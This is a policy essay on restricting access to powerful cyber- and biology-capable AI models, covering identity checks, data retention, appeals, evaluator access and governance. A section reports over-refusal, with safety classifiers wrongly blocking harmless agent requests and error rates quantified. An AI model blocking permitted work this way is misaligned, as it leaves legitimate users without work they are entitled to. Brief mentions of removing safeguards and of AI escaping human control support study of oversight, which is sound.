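A small hospital doesn't write most of the software it runs, so it would have little direct use for Mythos. It benefits when Microsoft or an open-source project repairs that software, but only if somebody at the hospital installs the update and checks that the equipment still works. A local water utility with one technician has the same problem. Defender-first access can leave both with more updates to install, and attackers can study those updates to find flaws in systems that haven't installed them yet.

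A Lawfare article by researchers who wrote the 2025 IAPS report made a similar criticism, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call for the federal government to lead a wider effort. Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to extend security tools to local authorities and critical infrastructure, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it left the funding unclear.

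The programme sends volunteer maintainers reports to process whether or not they take part. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help them, but the repair figures suggest that they need much more help of this kind. Foreign operators benefit from repairs to widely used software. But a power company in Brazil that wrote its own control system can't rely on Microsoft to search it for flaws, so it needs access to a capable model or a contractor who has that access.

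The June 2026 shutdown briefly took Mythos 5 away from every Glasswing partner, while attackers could still use other companies' models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, noted the pause in a critique of tiered access. It argued that there was a better strategy, because defenders have to find and patch flaws however good attackers' tools become. By that reasoning, a shutdown that interrupts defenders is worse than tiered access.

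The interruption probably did little harm to open-source projects, since they already had more reports than they could handle. It would have done more harm to companies searching their own code, because they could fix a flaw within days of finding it.

### Does the argument carry over to biology?

The argument is much weaker for biology because countermeasures take much longer. Ghost's developers released a fix in a day, and any site owner could copy it for free. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, nearly 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, but manufacturers still had to produce billions of doses. A lead of four to seven months, which evaluators have measured for cyber abilities, would have run out before the first vaccine was ready.

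Finding the weakness first is also less useful in biology than in software. A researcher who discovers a flaw in OpenSSL can report it to people who will remove it, but nobody can remove the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way, so a discovery about how to make a virus more dangerous may stay dangerous for decades. Searching for as many biological weaknesses as possible, as Glasswing's partners do with software, could therefore create more risk than it removes.

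Some defences work against many diseases at once, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new outbreaks and filtering indoor air. Governments can build these without a model that helps design viruses, so restricting access mainly gives them time to do it. They may have somewhat longer than it takes attackers to get a similar model, because attackers would still need materials and laboratory skill. Vaccine researchers would also benefit from using the restricted models, whether or not they got access before anyone else.

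## What do access rules cost, and who should make them?

Even when access rules work, they burden honest users, who hand over identity documents, leave records of what they asked and sometimes get refused anyway. Other honest people never qualify. Developers and governments could reduce most of these burdens, but the people who bear them have little say in the rules.

### Identity documents and stored prompts

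OpenAI and Anthropic both ask more of users who want more capability, and both keep records:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before restricted cyber access | Individuals: adult, paid plan, identity document, physical security key. Organisations: details of their work and security experience | An application describing the security work, under a programme with three tiers |
| How long it keeps requests and answers | Up to 30 days for API customers, a default set in 2023 | 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability |
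| Customers who want nothing kept | Need a separate safety arrangement for GPT-6 Cyber | No exemption on these models |

A leaked identity document does lasting damage because its owner can't change their face or date of birth. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who broke into a contractor's systems might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. An AI company that hires an outside firm to check documents, as OpenAI did with Persona, takes a similar risk. It can reduce that risk by requiring the firm to delete each photo after the check.

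Stored prompts can reveal more about a customer than a passport does. A month of requests from a security team, for example, describes which of its employer's systems are weak. A provider may also have to keep text longer than it promised. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had not stored their text. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on it has not kept up with the technology.

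Some customers can't let an AI provider store their data. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, for example, and a hospital may have promised patients that nobody outside the hospital will hold their records. If providers offer their best models only with data retention, these customers have to break confidentiality or use a weaker model.

A provider could shorten the retention period, keep only the requests that a classifier flags, or encrypt the records so that two departments must agree before anyone reads them. The first two options would make some attacks harder to detect. If a provider cut its retention period from 30 days to seven, a thief would find about a quarter as much text, but an investigator would see only the last week of a three-week attack. Encryption would hinder detection the least because the records still exist, but it wouldn't protect them from a court order.

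### Proving a qualification without giving a name

A privacy-preserving credential would let users prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. Suppose a professional body for security testers checks Maria's passport and certificate once. It signs a digital credential, which her phone stores with a secret number, s. When she applies to an AI company for access, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid credential from a body the company accepts. The company can check the proof without learning her name.

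Maria could still open fifty accounts this way, so the phone also calculates a code:

code = H(s, company's name)

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a string that nobody can practically reverse. The proof also covers the code, so Maria can't make up a new one. Because she gets the same code every time she applies to OpenAI, the company can refuse her a second account, meter her use and ban her. Her code at Anthropic is different, so the two companies can't use the codes to match their records.

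A credential of this kind could prove that someone is an adult, holds a current licence, works for a certain type of organisation or lives in a permitted country. If governments issued suitable credentials, it could also prove citizenship, which Anthropic had no way to check when the Commerce Department sent its letter in June.

The credential could not prove what Maria intends to do, or that she is the one using her phone. It is also only as reliable as the body that issued it. The text of her requests may still identify her, and so may the facts she proves, if she is one of six people who test water systems in Iceland. Companies would find it harder to notice a customer who splits a project among several of them, because each would see a different code for that customer, with nothing to link the codes.

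If someone used an anonymous credential to carry out an attack, investigators would have only a code, not a name. The issuer could keep a way to unmask a user under a court order, but then somebody would again hold a list of names. Anonymity is a serious drawback for the most dangerous capabilities, because the main benefit of verifying those users is being able to hold someone responsible. Anonymous credentials suit lower tiers better, where a provider mostly wants to know that a user is an adult with only one account.

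### Wrongful refusal

A low error rate can still cause many interruptions when software makes the requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and an agent makes 200 requests to finish a job. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent meets at least one block is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 18%. In practice errors cluster, so an agent that works on encryption may be blocked on every job while one that arranges travel never is. Anthropic decided in August to cut its biology blocks by about 85%, which suggests that the first version had stopped a lot of harmless work.

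Providers could publish their safeguards' error rates for each profession as well as overall, so that biologists and security engineers can see how often the errors affect them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that developers offer a transparent appeals process with a fast track for researchers. An appeal that takes a week is of little use to a team responding to a break-in, so the quickest remedy for a single refusal is probably an automatic second check by a slower, more accurate classifier.

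### Small firms

Qualifying for a tier takes as much work for a small applicant as for a large one. If the application and yearly review take 200 hours, that is nearly 3% of the working year of a four-person firm and about 0.003% for a company with 4,000 staff. A small firm is also less likely to have a compliance officer, an isolated test network or a record of published security work.

OpenAI also bans building its restricted model into products for customers. The ban limits the capability to known users, but it stops a start-up from using the model in a scanner for small hospitals, which have no security team to apply for access themselves. The ban therefore favours organisations that already have good defences.

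If several providers accepted the same application, a small firm would have to complete it only once. A professional body or larger customer could also vouch for the firm. But one mistaken approval would then give access to several companies' models, so providers would need to share withdrawn approvals as quickly as new ones.

### People and countries left outside

The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to apply for a hacking model, but an identity check on ordinary accounts would shut them out. Many more people have documents that a foreign contractor's software doesn't recognise, or work for organisations that aren't in any register it can search.

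Whole countries can lose access too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight. It predicts that other governments will invest more in their own models or rely on open-weight ones. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

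Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February, four months before the Commerce letter, so American restrictions didn't start this movement. But each sudden cut-off strengthens the case for such projects. When a foreign customer switches from Claude to a downloaded model, Anthropic's classifiers no longer cover that customer's use, so exclusion can weaken the monitoring that access rules depend on.

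National cybersecurity agencies could reduce the problem by vouching for hospitals and utilities in their own countries. An American company can't easily judge a water utility in Ghana, but Ghana's cybersecurity authority probably can. Some governments would also vouch for their spies or leave out their critics, so the developer would still need the power to refuse.

### What researchers can't study

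In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to learn what access such work requires. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied only models the researchers could access internally, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open models and five used an API.

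The sample exaggerates the companies' share because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The interviews are better evidence of the effect on research. Seven of the 12 interviewees said that academics chose projects largely based on what access was available, and some had dropped projects for lack of it. Eight complained that they knew too little about the models behind an API. One published study attributed a model's behaviour to a training method, but its author later learned that the developer had not used that method on the model.

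Ordinary API access was enough for many tests of how models behave, but research on why they behave that way often required fine-tuning or access to the model's internals. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would let them see the probability of each output token, fine-tune the model and learn more about how it was trained. It would also keep old versions available so that researchers could repeat experiments after the developer had withdrawn a model from general use.

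*Model access for third-parties*, which predates the restricted models of 2026, warns of a growing "model access gap" between a frontier laboratory's employees and outsiders. The gap limits what outsiders can test, and if the strongest models do much of the work in AI safety research, researchers without them will fall behind in that too.

Researchers need permission as well as technical access. A researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards looks much like an attacker and may lose their account. Mozilla recommends a safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith research) and an access programme run by an independent body, so that developers don't choose their own critics.

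### RUSI's framework for secure access

Developers have a reasonable objection to all this, which is that every outsider with deep access is another way in for a thief. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match the access an evaluator gets to the risk it creates. Their RUSI report draws on three workshops and on 39 experts, and it uses three levels of access:

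| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Answers to prompts and basic documentation | Basic checks and searches for weaknesses |
| AL2, grey box | Some internal data, such as token probabilities; fine-tuning; details of training and safeguards | Better tests of what the model can do at its worst |
| AL3, white box | Weights, internal states, training data and the company's own findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

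A matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model, removal of its safeguards and stolen passwords. The ability to change a model's internals carries the highest risk and the ability to send prompts one of the lowest, though even prompting could help someone distil the model.

The proposed controls follow from the ratings. An evaluator who needs to read the weights might do so in a secure environment that prevents copying. Developers would vet evaluators and check their security beforehand, and passwords would expire automatically so nobody keeps access because an administrator forgot to remove it. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on what "adequate access" means, share standards for providing it, and revise the matrix as incidents happen.

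The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. Google supported the work, which covers only closed models and doesn't deal with access for regulators. Its main practical value is that a developer can no longer refuse all deep access just because some of it is dangerous. The developer would have to say which risk it fears and why the matching control isn't enough.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported two examples of that risk. Attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit, though the key worked only for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses.

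### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic went further than most of these proposals when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

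Two reports METR published on 5 November show what deep access can achieve and where it falls short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only API access could hardly have challenged Anthropic on that point.

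METR published its main conclusions openly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that confidential details could help its competitors move faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how the company uses AI to speed up its research. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, even though METR says much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

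In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. By this argument, a published experiment that others can repeat does more to resolve questions about risk than a trusted evaluator can. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

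METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that its building also hosts some of them. The criticism came a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the November reports show that METR is willing to disagree in public. But the objection about revocable authority still holds. In METR's pilot study of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participant could withdraw at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners for a report it dislikes.

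### Companies, governments or an independent body

Three kinds of organisation could control the tiers, each with different weaknesses:

| | Company | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its models best, but knows less about hospitals or power grids | Knows about threats, some of them secret, but relies on developers for technical detail | Can be high, but few people qualify and companies compete to hire them |
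| Speed | Can act within hours | Fast by order, slow by regulation | Slow until it has staff and access |
| Conflicts of interest | Earns more from looser access and can shut out competitors | Uses the models itself and may want them first | May depend on companies for access or money |
| Accountability | Owes little to rejected applicants | Courts and legislators can review decisions they know about | Weak unless a law sets its duties |
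| Political favour | Officials can put pressure on it | Most exposed | Less exposed if its funding and terms are secure |

GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early proposal for structured access, suggested letting a trusted, neutral third party decide which uses to permit. This addresses the problem of the company's commercial interest. But a third party that depends on the company's consent has the same problem as METR, and one that depends on a minister's goodwill has a political version of that problem.

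The risk of political favouritism is more worrying when the government makes its decisions in secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts Executive Order 14409 with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where officials variously publish criteria, invite comments and leave records that courts or journalists can examine later. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and appoint independent experts, all under powers set out in published law. Although that law covers inspecting models and not choosing their customers, it shows that a government can get deep access without a secret threshold.

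Companies would also gain from common rules. Without them, each developer negotiates with the government alone. According to RUSI's commentary, a company already in dispute with officials has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request.

No single organisation does well on every row, so there is good reason to divide the work. Legislators or a standards agency could set the criteria, since these affect people who are not the developer's customers. The developer could decide individual applications, because it is fast and already has the account records. An independent body could hear appeals and audit the results. The government would keep the power to block access in an emergency, but would have to justify using it afterwards. This arrangement is slower and more expensive than leaving everything to the developer, so it makes sense only for the most restricted tiers.

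### How much has to stay secret?

In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the White House a letter asking it to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Stan reports that they argued secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else not knowing what the framework requires. A large developer that has seen the framework can plan its tests and release dates around it, while a smaller competitor may not find out what officials want until it has a model ready to launch.

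The criticism is strongest for companies close to the frontier and for organisations that want to become trusted partners. Most small developers are years away from building a model that meets the threshold, so they lose little for now. Large developers also face review delays. But investors and customers may prefer a company that knows the rules, so secrecy can affect competition before any small developer faces a review.

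There are serious security reasons to keep some things secret, beyond stopping developers from tuning their models to the benchmark. Publishing a threshold would show rival governments which abilities worry the United States and how well it can measure them. Attackers would learn from a list of partners where to find powerful models with fewer safeguards.

None of these arguments applies to the criteria for partners, the deadlines or the right to an explanation. Published criteria might help a front company prepare a convincing application, but that depends on what applicants have to show, because a good reputation is much easier to fake than a working water system.

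The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a division along these lines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria that define trusted partners by their function. The benchmark would stay classified, but outside assessors would check it. According to the paper, the NSA's director now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

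The Department of Defense would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as the assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, works in a similar way.

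The proposal deals with conflicts of interest on the developers' side better than on the government's. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so the department would choose and pay the assessors who check its own agency. Assessors might still report a technical disagreement, but they would find it harder to report that officials were favouring a political ally. The extra step would also take time, though the Federation of American Scientists considers the delay manageable. Even so, published criteria would be a large improvement for applicants, who currently can't tell whether they are eligible.

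### One rejected application

Suppose Amina runs a four-person firm in Nairobi that tests hospital software. She applies to an American developer for its restricted cyber model and gets a one-line refusal. She doesn't know whether the developer suspects her, couldn't read her documents or simply prefers larger customers. Under fairer rules, her case might go like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
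| 0 | Amina sends her company's registration and letters from two hospitals |
| 10 | The developer refuses in writing, gives two reasons and explains how to appeal |
| 17 | She sends an extract from Kenya's business register and a clearer letter from one hospital |
| 31 | A different reviewer approves her for six months, on test systems only |
| 213 | Her access ends unless she has renewed it |

**Notice.** The developer has to tell Amina what it has refused, what she can still use and whether a person or a program decided. It also needs a deadline for deciding, because an application that stays "under review" for a year is in effect a refusal that nobody can challenge. If the developer were cutting off an existing customer during an attack, it could act first and send the notice afterwards.

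Reasons must be specific enough to answer. In Amina's case, the identity contractor couldn't find her firm in its database, and one hospital didn't specify in its letter whether she could test live systems. She can correct both problems in a week, but she couldn't have if the developer had written only "risk signals".

Some reasons, such as a warning from an intelligence agency, are too sensitive to share. The developer could then give her the gist and let a reviewer with security clearance see the rest. British courts use a similar arrangement, in which cleared lawyers examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who can't see it. This is a poor substitute for answering the evidence oneself, but better than no review.

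An appeal must go to a second reviewer who did not make the first decision and has the power to reverse it. A support address meets neither condition. The reviewer should also be able to grant limited approval. Amina's limited approval lets her start work, and lets the developer see how she uses the model before allowing more.

Reviewing appeals from people refused access to a restricted tier need not take much staff time. If a developer refuses 1,000 applicants a year, 30% appeal, and each appeal takes three hours, the total is 900 hours, about half of one person's working year. The same procedure would be unworkable for every blocked request from millions of users.

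An approval should end on a fixed date because staff leave and firms change hands. A refusal should also expire, or a mistake from 2026 could keep counting against Amina at every provider that shares the record. The developer should also delete her documents once it no longer needs them for the account or an appeal.

Amina's appeal corrects one mistake, but it can't show whether the developer routinely turns away small African firms. An outside auditor could check by re-deciding a random sample of refusals. If the auditor disagreed with 10 out of 50, the best estimate would be that 20% of all refusals were wrong, with a plausible range of about 11% to 33%. The auditor should check approvals in the same way, since a developer that only had to justify refusals could avoid criticism by approving almost everyone. Comparing the results by country and company size would show where mistakes are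 most common, provided the developer had recorded its reasons at the time.
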